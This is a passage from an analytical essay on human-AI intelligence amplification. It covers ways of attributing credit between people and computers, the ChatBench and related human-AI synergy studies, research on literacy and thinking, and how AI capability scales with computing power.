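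The scale of the scores also matters. Suppose both tests have a pass mark of 80 and only passing counts. In each case the person and the computer fail alone but pass together, so removing either one loses the whole score. The Shapley value therefore gives each member half the credit in both pairs, even though the pairs are very different.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide credit among three AI agents that answer medical questions as a team, based on scores for the answers that each subset of the team would give. In one experiment, the agents work on separate subproblems and their answers are simply put together at the end. Because each agent's contribution is separate, the credit is much easier to divide than it would be for the engineer and the pump program.

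### Which measure suits which question

A firm deciding whether to keep paying for the pump program needs to know the loss from removing the computer. To decide whether to keep paying the engineer, it needs to know the loss from removing the engineer, which will be negative if the engineer keeps overruling good designs. Shapley values suit dividing a fixed amount, such as prize money, because they always add up to the total.

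The effect of quality matters most to a firm that is hiring engineers or choosing between programs. It's easy to misread, because the share of variation that comes from engineers or programs depends on the mix of each in the firm. Suppose that a careful engineer scores 50 with an old program and 80 with a new one, and a careless engineer scores 45 and 60. All the variation in results comes from the engineers in a firm that has bought everyone the new program, and from the programs in a firm that employs only careful engineers and is halfway through the upgrade. A careful engineer with the new program scores 80 in both firms.

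Lewontin made this criticism of biologists who measure the influence of genes by the share of variation associated with them. The answer depends on which genes and environments are common in the population. If everyone has the same gene, it will explain none of the variation, however much it matters. He wanted biologists to study the full table of what each combination of genes and environment produces. For the engineers, that table has four entries. It shows that giving everyone the new program widens the gap between the engineers from 5 points to 20, which a single percentage would not show.

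A person's skill may predict little about how well a team performs, as has increasingly been the case for chess skill in human-computer chess teams. Such a finding concerns the effect of having a more or less skilled person, so it doesn't show that the team could do without one.

### People, GPT-4o and Llama

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected the scores needed to calculate these measures. They took 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a standard test for language models, and paid people recruited online to answer some of them. Each person answered three questions alone and then worked on nine others with a randomly assigned chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. Some people had to answer each question alone before they could consult the chatbot. Everyone got ten cents for each correct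 answer, and nobody could copy and paste the questions. Both models are far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed 11,008 answers from 667 people in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. Alone, people got 55.5 per cent of the questions right, GPT-4o got 71 per cent and Llama got 39 per cent. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions and people's ability, working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by an estimated 24 percentage points on average, and working with Llama by 16. It's surprising that Llama helped so much, since it did worse alone than the people did. The 32-point gap between the models shrank to about six points when people worked with them.

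However, those scores for the models come from tests in which the model had to reply with a single letter, while the chatbots in the pairs could give answers of any length. Chang and colleagues also let the models answer freely and then used GPT-4o to pick out the final answer. Averaged over all the questions, GPT-4o's score rose to 87 per cent and Llama's to 64 per cent. The pairs scored about 78 per cent with GPT-4o and 71 per cent with Llama.

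The next table applies the measures to these averages. Its Shapley shares count only points above 25 per cent, the score expected from random guessing with four options. The averages are raw, so the gains differ somewhat from Riedl and Weidmann's adjusted ones.

| Model, and how it answered when alone | Person alone | Model alone | Pair | Loss from removing the computer | Loss from removing the person | Computer's Shapley share |
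|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single letter | 58 | 71 | 78 | 20 | 7 | 62% |
| GPT-4o, free text | 58 | 87 | 78 | 20 | −9 | 77% |
| Llama, single letter | 61 | 39 | 71 | 10 | 32 | 26% |
| Llama, free text | 61 | 64 | 71 | 10 | 7 | 53% |

Pairs using Llama show complementarity on both tests. Pairs using GPT-4o show it only when the test limits the model to answering with a letter, where they score 7 points higher than GPT-4o alone. When GPT-4o can write freely, the pairs score 9 points lower than it does alone. The free-text test seems fairer because it is closer to what the chatbots did in the experiment. Human-AI pairs also do worse than their better member on average across many studies.

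GPT-4o supplied between 62 and 77 per cent of what its pairs scored above guessing, as measured by the Shapley value, so much of the intelligence on these questions came from the computer. Llama's share is about a quarter or about a half for the same conversations, depending on how Llama was tested alone. Anyone who reports a computer's share therefore has to say how they tested the computer alone, as well as which measure they used.

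Chang and colleagues also examined over 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o alone had answered the same question correctly in 50 out of 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36 per cent of those conversations. Users had often asked a slightly different question or left out information the model needed.

Some pairs did the opposite, succeeding on questions that GPT-4o alone got right less than 10 per cent of the time. In 49 per cent of those conversations it was GPT-4o that gave the right answer, though it would hardly ever have done so without the person's prompts.

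Chang and colleagues also could not reliably predict how a pair would do from tests of its members. A formula that combined people's accuracy and the model's accuracy on each question had a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63 with the pairs' accuracy. Some of the shortfall is noise, since only a handful of pairs answered each question. But if this kind of unpredictability is a reason to treat a person and a computer as one system, it is probably a reason to treat these pairs that way.

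### Whether people just copied the answers

A person with a computer can outperform the same person working alone simply by copying the computer's answers. Riedl and Weidmann call this "substitution". They use "synergy" for gains that come from the joint process, which includes judging whose answer to trust.

To tell the two apart, they looked at questions the model could not solve, meaning those it got right less than half the time. People still did better on these questions with the model than alone. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of being right alone would have risen to about 69 per cent with the model, compared with about 80 per cent on questions the model could solve.

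This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Riedl and Weidmann used the single-letter scores to decide which questions a model could not solve. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 49 per cent when it answered with a single letter and 85 per cent when it could write out its working. Many of the "unsolvable" questions must have been ones the chatbot could answer correctly in conversation.

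Another part of the analysis avoids this problem by using the free-text scores. It covers combinations of person and question where the person and the model would each probably have failed alone. Pairs scored 4.6 points higher there than they would have by always deferring to the more accurate member (95 per cent interval 0.9 to 8.1). People who were unusually good at working with AI did better still, scoring 7 points more than a pair would if it succeeded whenever either member would have. The interval for that result, 0.2 to 13.5, only just excludes zero, but the result is the best evidence in the study that some right answers came from neither member alone.

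People also showed some judgement about when to listen to the model. In 1,395 cases, exactly one of the two was correct: the person's first answer or the model's answer. Someone who stuck with their own answer 60 per cent of the time, whether or not it was right, would keep 60 per cent of their right answers and adopt 40 per cent of the model's. The two rates would add up to 100 per cent for anyone choosing this way, whatever percentage they used. The actual rates added up to 147 per cent.

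Riedl and Weidmann also divided the information about whether the final answer would be right into four parts: what was found only in the person's first answer, only in the model's score, in both, and only in the combination of the two. The last part was positive, as they expected, but the part found only in the model's score was zero. They explain that this happened because they had reduced the model to a yes or no for each question, leaving out what it wrote in the chat. Taken at face value, the zero would mean that the computer contributed nothing unique, even though it raised people's scores by 16 to 24 points in the experiment.

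### Two abilities

Riedl and Weidmann also asked whether the people who are best at answering questions alone are the best at answering them with AI. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts people's ability and the difficulty of questions on one scale. If p is the chance of a right answer, then

- alone: ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − β
- with AI: ln(p / (1 − p)) = κ − (β + γ)

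Here θ is a person's ability without AI, κ is their ability with AI, β is the difficulty of the question, and γ is how much that difficulty changes when AI is available. A model with two abilities per person predicted held-out answers clearly better than a model with one.

The correlation between people's ability working alone and their ability with AI was 0.34. It was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, which measures θ better. Even using the higher figure, Riedl and Weidmann calculate that at least 38 per cent of the variation in ability with AI is unrelated to ability working alone. They make no claims about individuals because three questions are far too few to rank anyone.

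The variance in people's performance fell by about 59 per cent when they had AI. Those who did worst alone gained the most, partly because the best had little room to improve. A given advantage in solo ability made less than half as much difference to performance with AI as without it.

To find out what makes people good at working with AI, Riedl and Weidmann had a separate language model rate people's prompts for signs that they were thinking about what information the chatbot had and needed. People with higher ratings did better with AI, but there was no clear sign that they did better alone. They may only have written better prompts, since a clear and complete prompt gets a better answer whether or not its writer was thinking about the chatbot. Riedl and Weidmann accept that they can't rule out this explanation.

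These results allow a rough comparison of the effects of the person and the model. On a question that a typical person with GPT-4o has a 78 per cent chance of getting right, someone one standard deviation better at working with AI would have about an 88 per cent chance. That is a difference of ten points, while switching from Llama to GPT-4o made a difference of about six. So in this experiment the choice of person mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Lewontin's warning applies here, because the experiment used only two models. If one of them had been a leading model of 2026, the choice of model could have mattered much more, even with the same people and questions.

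### One-way advice

Vinge complained in 1993 that decision support systems, programs that help people make choices, might be too "oracular". He wanted the user to guide the program as much as the program informed the user. Riedl and Weidmann applied their methods to an experiment that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, in which the AI was this kind of oracle. It displayed an answer, its confidence and usually an explanation, but people could not ask it questions. The data cover 65,840 answers from 1,621 people, who judged whether book and beer reviews were favourable or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

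| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | +6.3 points | −10.9 points |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | +11.3 points | −13.2 points |
| LSAT logic | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | +24.7 points | −14.2 points |

The pairs did better than either member alone on all three tasks, so by the removal measures they look better than the pairs with GPT-4o. But the gain came entirely from questions where the AI was right. On all 23 questions where it was wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who worked alone. The pairs achieved between 21 and 38 per cent of the gain they would have made if they had always taken the AI's answer when it was right and otherwise done as well as a person alone. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger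 pool, the advantage over the better member held up for the reviews but not for the LSAT, which had only 20 questions.

Riedl and Weidmann conclude that conversation produces a kind of gain that one-way advice does not. They may well be right, but the tasks and the AI systems differed as well as the form of the advice. In the one-way experiment, everyone saw a wrong answer whenever the AI was "wrong", whereas in the chats a model that had failed the single-letter test could still give the right answer. This probably explains some of the contrast. A better test would give people the same questions and the same model, and let only half of them reply to it.

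### Whether the superintelligence would come from the AI

In 2014, members of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* briefly argued about where a human-AI team's intelligence would come from, in the comments on *SRG 4*, the group's fourth discussion post. One member claimed that a team of humans with better and better weak AI "has no upper limit to intelligence" and could keep the development of AI under control. Someone replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI, not from the people. A further reply conceded this but insisted that without human initiative, creativity and skill with powerful tools, the AI's capabilities "would not come into action".

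Both sides can be right, as in the case where the computer scores 0 alone. The pair scores 80, and it would lose 60 of those points without the computer and all 80 without the person. The two losses don't have to add up to the pair's score, so most of the performance can depend on the computer while all of it depends on the person.

If a computer scores nothing alone, its Shapley value can never be more than half of the pair's total score, however powerful it becomes. The computer gets half of what it adds to the person's score, and the person gets the other half plus the person's score alone. If a person who scores 20 alone scored 10,000 with a computer, the person's Shapley value would be 5,010 and the computer's 4,990. This is a good reason to use another measure when asking where superintelligence comes from.

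However, a person can be necessary without contributing much. If all the person does is press the start button, anybody else would do just as well, and the results will vary only with the quality of the computer. The commenter clearly had a larger role in mind. Riedl and Weidmann's results give some support to the commenter's point about skill with tools, since people differed in how well they worked with the same model. The results don't test initiative, because the researchers chose all the questions.

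The same is true of most tests of a computer "alone". GPT-4o got 87 per cent without help, but somebody still had to decide what to ask it. Suppose an engineer sets a goal for an agent to work on overnight, then goes home. The agent does everything in a comparison that starts after the engineer leaves, but if the comparison starts an hour earlier, removing the engineer means the agent never gets the job.

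## Whether computers differ in kind from writing and libraries

The measures of a computer's share would work just as well for a book. If an engineer scores 40 without a handbook and 60 with one, removing the handbook lowers the score by 20 points and its Shapley value is 10, but nobody would conclude that the handbook is intelligent. If a computer is only a better handbook, faster hardware continues a trend of intelligence amplification that is thousands of years old. But the history of writing may be a poor guide to what a person and a computer can become if the computer is something new.

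The argument that it is new goes like this:

1. Writing stores results but carries out no steps.
2. The reader must therefore do all the processing.
3. So the reader's time limits how useful a library can be.
4. A computer carries out steps itself.
5. So the computer's contribution can grow while the person stays the same.

A step here means an operation that turns some symbols into others, such as multiplying two digits. Licklider drew a similar contrast (quoted in *Key Quotes*). He thought people had grown accustomed to using books and libraries passively, whereas a programmed computer is a medium in which "premises will flow into consequences".

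### Paper, tables and beads

Michael Nielsen (2015), in slides on Engelbart's report, asks for the product of 427 and 784. This is hard for an unaided person and easy with paper and pencil, and he finds it strange that wood pulp and graphite should make the difference. The person still does all the work, nine single-digit multiplications and some adding. The paper only keeps 1,708, 34,160 and 298,900 in view until the person can add them up to get 334,768. Paper therefore adds a lot to joint performance without carrying out any of the steps.

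Nielsen also asks how much paper can help. In long multiplication, paper removes the limit set by memory but not the one set by time. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 81 single-digit multiplications, which is a few minutes' work. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a million, which at one per second without a break would last more than eleven days. Better paper wouldn't shorten this. A computer needs a small fraction of a second once it has the numbers.

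Printed tables of logarithms are a harder case because they do seem to save the reader some steps. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of the two numbers. To multiply 427 by 784, a reader can look up their logarithms, 2.63043 and 2.89432, add them to get 5.52475, and look up which number has that logarithm. The answer is about 334,770, which is close enough for most purposes. Three look-ups and one addition replace the nine multiplications. The people who made the table did the rest of the work years earlier, so a book can supply steps that somebody has already carried out.

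That only works for questions somebody anticipated. A table of the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers would have 810,000 entries, which would fit in a few thick books. The same table for nine-digit numbers would have about 8 × 10¹⁷ entries, too many to print. Logarithm tables are much smaller because they need an entry only for each number, not each pair, but few problems have such a shortcut. The first premise is therefore safer if it claims only that writing carries out no *new* steps.

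An abacus doesn't carry out steps either. The user moves every bead, including the ones that carry a ten. The geared adding machine that Blaise Pascal built in the 1640s carried the ten by itself, so devices that carry out steps are about three centuries older than the electronic computer.

Even a typewriter is on the computer's side of that boundary, because Engelbart counted the linkage between its keys and the ink marks as a process that the artifact executes without human intervention. So carrying out steps is not enough to support the conclusion about growth. The number of steps that follow from one human action matters more. On an abacus one step follows, and on a typewriter or an adding machine only a few more do, however well made the machine is. The engineer's pump program runs for twelve hours after one command, and each improvement in hardware lets it do more in that time.

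The computer's speed determines whether the engineer gets an answer from the pump program at all. An ordinary processor can carry out a trillion steps in a few minutes, which would take a person about 32,000 years at one step per second. Someone might still object that the computer adds only speed, since a patient person with enough paper could in principle follow the program line by line. Whether to call this gap in speed a difference of degree is partly a choice of words.

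### Libraries, search engines and agents

A person who reads a book a week for sixty years will read about 3,100 books, and a large library has millions. The economist Herbert Simon described the general problem in a 1971 essay: "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015).

An index helps with this in the same way as a table of logarithms. Somebody has already gone through the books and noted which pages mention seals, so the reader doesn't have to. A librarian can do more than an index, by comparing several sources to answer a question nobody has asked before. The reader of a library with staff therefore doesn't have to do all the processing. But a person still has to do it, and the library can answer more such questions only by employing more librarians.

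A search engine finds texts, as a librarian would, but usually leaves the reading to the user. If it already answers in half a second, one that is ten times faster will save less than half a second. So some uses of a computer, such as only displaying a handbook, don't show the supposed difference in kind from writing and libraries.

Engelbart imagined a cheap pocket device, halfway between a book and a search engine. It would take cartridges that each held as much as an unabridged dictionary, and it could display a one-paragraph definition in under three seconds. He wondered how people's vocabulary, schooling and willingness to explore other fields would change if looking things up were that easy. These would be large effects, and they would come from faster retrieval alone.

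Engelbart's 1962 report also notes that a computer, unlike a paper document, can show a reader views that are not stored anywhere. For example, it can collect every statement that bears on one consideration in an argument, or replace a specialist's terms with the reader's own definitions. Engelbart thought the computer's internal record could be so complicated that a person would find it nearly incomprehensible, except in small pieces, but that the person wouldn't need to understand it as long as the views made sense.

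The AI agent that works overnight comes closest to the argument's picture of a computer. It can search for documents, read them, try out designs and leave a one-page report, so the engineer only has to read that page. But if it leaves hundreds of files that the engineer has to check, the engineer's time is the limit again, as it was in the library. *Information and Attention* quotes Simon's rule that a new computer or department reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. So the conclusion that a computer's contribution can grow while the person stays the same holds only if what the person has to read and check grows more slowly than what the computer does.

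### A library ten times larger and a computer ten times faster

Suppose the engineer can study ten pump designs a day. A library holds 10,000 recorded designs, and a program can generate and score 10,000 designs a night. If the library grows to 100,000 designs and a faster computer lets the program handle 100,000 a night, the engineer can still study only ten a day.

If nobody has sorted the library, the engineer has to choose ten designs at random, and these will be no better in the larger library than in the smaller one. A library that ranks all its designs by efficiency is exactly as useful as the program, because the engineer can take the top ten. The gain from the tenfold increase is modest with either the program or the ranked library. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10,000 random designs will on average be about 3.9 standard deviations better than a typical design, and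 the best of 100,000 about 4.4.

The computer's advantage appears when the engineer changes the question. Suppose the engineer sees that nobody could clean the most efficient pumps and wants a new ranking that takes cleaning into account. The program can produce one by the next morning. A person scoring one design a minute would need 167 hours for the smaller library and 1,667 hours, or about 42 working weeks, for the larger one.

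| | Library grows from 10,000 to 100,000 designs | Computer goes from 10,000 to 100,000 designs a night |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has ranked the designs | No gain | Modest gain, because the program ranks them |
| Somebody has ranked them by the right criterion | Modest gain | The same modest gain |
| The engineer changes the criterion | No gain until somebody scores 100,000 designs again | The same modest gain by the next morning |

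The library is better for facts that can't be calculated. For example, the engineer may need to know whether a particular seal has ever failed in salt water. If a collection of this size has a 5 per cent chance of containing such a report, ten independent collections together have about a 40 per cent chance, and a good index would let the engineer find it in minutes. A faster processor doesn't help if nobody has recorded the failure. An agent that can search the larger library has the advantages of both, which is one reason the distinction between libraries and computers is less clear-cut now than in Licklider's day.

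### The case for continuity

Engelbart saw computers as the latest in a long series of aids, and wrote that "artificial intelligence" had, in a very real sense, been developing for centuries. He described four stages in how people handle ideas. In the first, people think without words. For example, someone letting a door swing shut pictures a person behind them carrying hot coffee and puts out an arm to stop the door. In the second, they use symbols in their heads. A shepherd who has numbers can keep track of 27 sheep by counting them instead of remembering what each one looks like. In the third, they move symbols around outside their heads, with a stick in the sand or a pencil on paper. In the fourth, a machine moves the symbols for them.

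He also thought that people owe most of their abilities to such aids. A person with the same native abilities who grew up in a society without these aids couldn't drive through traffic, request a book from a library or call a committee meeting. Human brains have probably changed little in the past few thousand years, so on this view modern people are more capable because of their equipment and training. If equipment already accounts for most of the difference between the engineer and a prehistoric hunter, it's hard to see why more equipment should create a new kind of entity.

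The psychologist Merlin Donald gave this view a longer history in *Origins of the Modern Mind* (1991). He counted the use of external memory, such as pictures and writing, as one of three great transitions in human thought, along with speech and the ability to communicate by acting things out. External records last longer than memories, have almost unlimited room, and can be rearranged. In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), Clark argued that human brains are unusually good at making tools, whether pens or phones, part of the way they think. His parity principle supports the same view.

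These arguments show that people gained a great deal from equipment before computers existed, but not that those gains came about in the same way as gains from computers. People using writing still carried out the steps themselves, but they could put the steps in a better order, forget less and consult the results of earlier people's work. Engelbart called the fourth stage "automated", and the dispute is about whether this automation makes computers different in kind. Computers could belong to the same series as writing and still differ in kind, since Donald thought each of his transitions changed how the mind is organised.

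### What literacy does to thinking

Writing might also improve the reader's thinking. Engelbart hypothesized that how people handle symbols outside their heads affects both their language and their capacity for effective thought. If so, it would be misleading to say that writing only stores results for readers to process, because literacy would also make readers better at processing them.

One of the oldest recorded criticisms of writing is in Plato's *Phaedrus*. Socrates tells a story in which Thamus warns Theuth, the inventor of letters, that letters will make people forgetful, because people will trust the written marks and stop practising their memory. Socrates later complains that written words seem intelligent, but if you question them they "always say only one and the same thing". Thamus's worry applies to computers at least as much as to books. Socrates's complaint is an early version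 of the claim that writing carries out no steps, and it doesn't apply to a chat assistant, which can answer a question about what it has just written.

Many twentieth-century scholars were much more hopeful about writing. The anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt argued in 1963 that a society without writing passes on its culture through a long chain of conversations. People forget whatever no longer matters, so they see the past mainly in terms of the present. Goody and Watt suggested that the spread of the alphabet in ancient Greece had important effects on society and thought. Cole and Cole (2006) point out in *Rethinking the Goody Myth* that Goody rejected from the start the idea that literacy by itself makes people rational, though readers often took him to mean this. He thought writing was necessary for such changes but not sufficient, and that secrecy or religious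 awe of the written word could limit its effects.

The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria had looked for such effects in Central Asia in the early 1930s. His book *The Making of Mind* describes five groups, ranging from illiterate women in remote villages to women at a teachers' school with two or three years of study. In one task, he showed people drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and asked which belonged together. Rakmat, an illiterate peasant of thirty, insisted on keeping all four, because tools are no use without wood. People with only a year or two of schooling readily sorted objects into categories such as animals or things made of glass.

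Luria also gave people short logical problems. He told them that all bears are white in the far north, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. Then he asked what colour the bears there are. Many illiterate villagers would not answer, and one told him that only somebody who had been there could say. The more educated groups concluded at once that the bears are white.

But people who refuse to reason from a stranger's premise may still be able to do it. When Luria's team pressed them to go by the words alone, some villagers reluctantly agreed that cotton couldn't grow in cold, damp England. Luria also reported that the villagers reasoned very well about matters that concerned them directly. His comparison can't isolate the effect of writing, because the people who could read had usually been to school, and many had helped to run collective farms.

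Researchers could study literacy separately from schooling among the Vai of Liberia, who learned their own script from one another, without schools or professional teachers. The Vai had invented the script about 150 years earlier, and 20 to 25 per cent of Vai men could read and write it. They used it mainly for letters, business accounts, and lists of who had given what at a funeral. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 Vai adults, including some who had been to school and some who could read only the Vai script.

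People with more years of schooling did better on the general tests, which included sorting and verbal reasoning. People who could read the Vai script but had not been to school did no better than people who couldn't read at all. In their later account, Cole and Cole mention one exception, which is that the Vai readers were better at sorting geometric figures in more than one way. The general tests also included memorising a list. Literacy in Vai made no substantial difference to that, so the study doesn't support Thamus either. But the test was short, and he was worried about a lifetime of habits.

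Scribner and Cole then studied what the Vai did with their script and designed tests that called for the same skills. They taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it, face to face and in a dictated letter. Men who could read and write Vai gave much fuller explanations than men who couldn't. The literate men usually began by saying what kind of game it was, just as Vai writers begin a letter by telling the reader what to expect.

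Another test drew on the difficulty of reading the Vai script, which has no spaces between words and no marks for tone. Readers often say the syllables aloud in different ways until they make sense. Experienced readers were better than everybody else at understanding recorded sentences that a speaker had broken into syllables, but they had no advantage when the sentences were broken into words. Schooling didn't help with syllables, according to Cole and Cole.

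So literacy in Vai improved people's thinking, but only in skills close to the ones they practised. Some people who couldn't read did well on every test. The Vai used writing for only a few purposes, and Scribner and Cole expected skills to transfer more widely where people use it for many. Goody objected that psychological tests measure short-term effects on individuals and miss what writing does to a culture over centuries. This is a fair objection, since no test of a Vai farmer could show what written records did for Greek geometry. But it is about how knowledge accumulates, and doesn't show that learning to read makes a person better at reasoning in general.

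Most of these tests also measured what literate people could do without using writing. A Vai man with a written list of 200 funeral gifts can say who gave what, but without the list he may remember no more than his neighbour. Writing may add much to what a person and a text can do together while doing little for the unaided mind. That fits Engelbart's view that amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system. It also means there is little evidence so far that writing, which can't process information itself, makes up for this by making its users much better at processing it.

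### Whether organisations already do what computers do

"Computer" was once a job title for a person who calculated by hand. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony produced new tables of logarithms by dividing the calculation into parts so simple that most of his workers only had to add and subtract. From de Prony's point of view, his office carried out new steps without him, and it could do more if he hired more people, while he stayed the same. The argument that computers differ in kind from writing and libraries assumes that only computers have these properties.

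The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, made the much broader claim that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, in a November 2025 talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. He argued that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures can all do things that no individual can. One of his examples is the *kaizen* system in Japanese factories after the Second World War. Managers gave assembly-line workers carefully chosen information about the rest of the process so that they could improve their own part. Nobody could teach every worker everything about making a car, so the managers had to guess what would matter most.

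Weyl is right that organisations outperform individuals, and the kaizen example shows that they run into the same shortage of attention as a person with a fast computer. Simon's rule applies equally to a computer and a new department. If anything that outperforms every individual is superintelligent, Vinge was predicting something that already existed. But he was writing about what a single user could do with a computer, and we can't infer that from corporations, because most people don't have one at their disposal.

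Organisations also grow by adding people. A thousand clerks could make one engineer far more capable, but there aren't enough people for everybody to have a thousand clerks. Everybody could have a computer that does as much arithmetic, and in rich countries nearly everybody already has one. Employing clerks also diverts their thinking from other work. Unlike a library or a firm of clerks, a computer carries out additional steps that no human has to think through.

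Extra clerks also can't speed up a calculation in which every step depends on the one before, but a processor that is ten times faster finishes it in a tenth of the time. This advantage is smaller when better hardware means more processors instead of faster ones, because adding processors has the same limitation as adding clerks.

A computer differs from writing only in degree in how well it stores and retrieves information, and probably also in how much it encourages people to neglect their own skills. It differs in kind because it carries out new steps, many of which can follow from a single human action. An organisation can do that too, so for a manager, a good computer differs from a good staff mainly in cost and speed. But a computer also differs in kind from a staff, because its capacity doesn't consist of other people's working hours and so can grow for everyone at once.

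## How capability grows when the hardware improves

When the engineer gets a faster machine, the gain in ability depends on how the machine uses the extra computing capacity and on how much of the work still has to wait for the engineer.

### Speed, copies and larger models

Better hardware can run the engineer's program faster. It can also run more copies of the program at once, which gets through more designs, though each run takes just as long. A company can also use it to train a larger AI model, or to train one for longer. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, often billions of them, to improve its outputs, so more training produces a different system, not just a faster one.

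Speed alone leads only to what Vinge called weak superhumanity. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. A week for the masters would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would have plenty of time to work out an escape. Vinge thought a mind this fast would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Copies of a human-level mind could divide work as people in an organisation do, but each copy would still be human-level. Training is a more likely route to strong superhumanity, a mind of higher quality.

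In 1998 the AI researcher Alexander Chislenko objected to inferring great intelligence from trends in hardware. If programmers can already model the intelligence of a small insect, he wrote, a million times the memory and speed would only give them "a lot of very fast insects". Anything better would need better design methods, which either slow humans would have to invent or programs would have to evolve.

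This is a good objection to relying on speed when a machine has to think alone, but it's weaker against a joint entity. The pump program isn't obviously cleverer than an insect, but it is useful to an engineer who supplies the understanding it lacks, and a faster one would be more useful. Training has also needed less human invention than Chislenko seems to have expected, because the same procedure on more hardware can produce a more capable model.

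### Computing power and performance in five fields

In some tasks, speed also improves the quality of the answers. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and judges the positions they lead to. If each player always had ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead would mean judging 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead would mean judging a million. Looking two moves further takes a hundred times as much calculation, but it may reveal a trap that a slower machine would miss.

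Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured how performance improved with computing power in five fields. They collected historical records of computer systems' performance and computing power, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. On such a line, every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount of performance.

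| Field | Measure | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather forecasting | Error in temperature, three days ahead | One third of a degree Fahrenheit less | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
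| Oil exploration at BP | Share of exploratory wells that find oil | 43 percentage points | 85% |

The quality of the data varies widely. The chess line is based on 31 observations and the Go line on 104, but Thompson and colleagues found only five protein-folding systems with usable figures on computing power. They had planned to study four oil companies but ended up with one. The BP figures also account for oil getting harder to find as companies use up the easier sites.

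Each doubling of computing power went with a gain of about 73 Elo points in chess and 74 in Go. A player with a 73-point advantage should score about 60 per cent against the weaker player, counting a draw as half a win. Thompson and colleagues conclude that linear improvement in these fields takes exponential growth in computing power. But the improvement looks linear partly because Elo points are a logarithmic measure of the odds. Ten times the computing power adds about 242 points in chess, which multiplies a program's odds against a given opponent by about four.

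The last column of the table is easy to over-interpret, because chess programs gained better algorithms over the same decades in which they gained faster machines. Fitting a straight line to the data therefore attributes some of the improvement from algorithms to computing power. Thompson and colleagues accept this, and say that their figures include the changes in algorithms needed to make use of the hardware. They also cite a calculation that a modern chess program would have played at world-champion level on an ordinary 1994 PC, whereas IBM needed a supercomputer to reach that level in 1997.

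The argument that more computing power causes better results relies on experiments in the fields themselves. For example, forecasters at the US weather agency, NOAA, can let a calculation that must normally finish within an hour run for two and see whether the forecast improves. The designers of IBM's chess machine, Deep Blue, had expected about 200 rating points from each tenfold increase in speed, which is close to the 242 in the records.

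According to NOAA records, the average error in temperature forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. These figures don't support Chislenko's claim that extra computing had already stopped improving the accuracy of weather forecasts. But he was right that these gains require large increases in computing power, since the agency's grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017.

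### Training, running and better algorithms

AI models have a similar pattern of diminishing returns. Their developers track the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training data. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) explains that, when developers use their compute efficiently, the loss L usually follows a power law in training compute C:

L is proportional to C^(−κ)

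If κ were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would reduce the loss by 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. But a small fall in the loss can make a large difference to what a model can do. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had experts grade the answers that models of various sizes, working alone, gave to professional tasks such as interpreting data and writing reports. The average grade rose by about half a point out of seven for every tenfold increase in training compute. The best model scored more than six, while professionals without AI averaged 3.5.

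Developers can also improve the quality of a model's outputs by using compute to run it after training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. One way is to run many copies. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of solving a problem, and an automatic test can recognise a correct solution. Ten independent attempts will include a correct one about 65 per cent of the time, and 50 attempts more than 99 per cent of the time. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, more attempts will not help. Without an automatic test, somebody has to read all 50 answers to find a correct one.

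The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing by a factor of about five each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a factor of about four each year over the last decade. Much of this growth has come from companies buying more chips, not only better ones. Thompson and colleagues also found that users in the five fields they studied had paid to increase their computing power faster than hardware improved.

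Better algorithms also let developers reach the same performance with less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold saving each year. Other estimates vary even more, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

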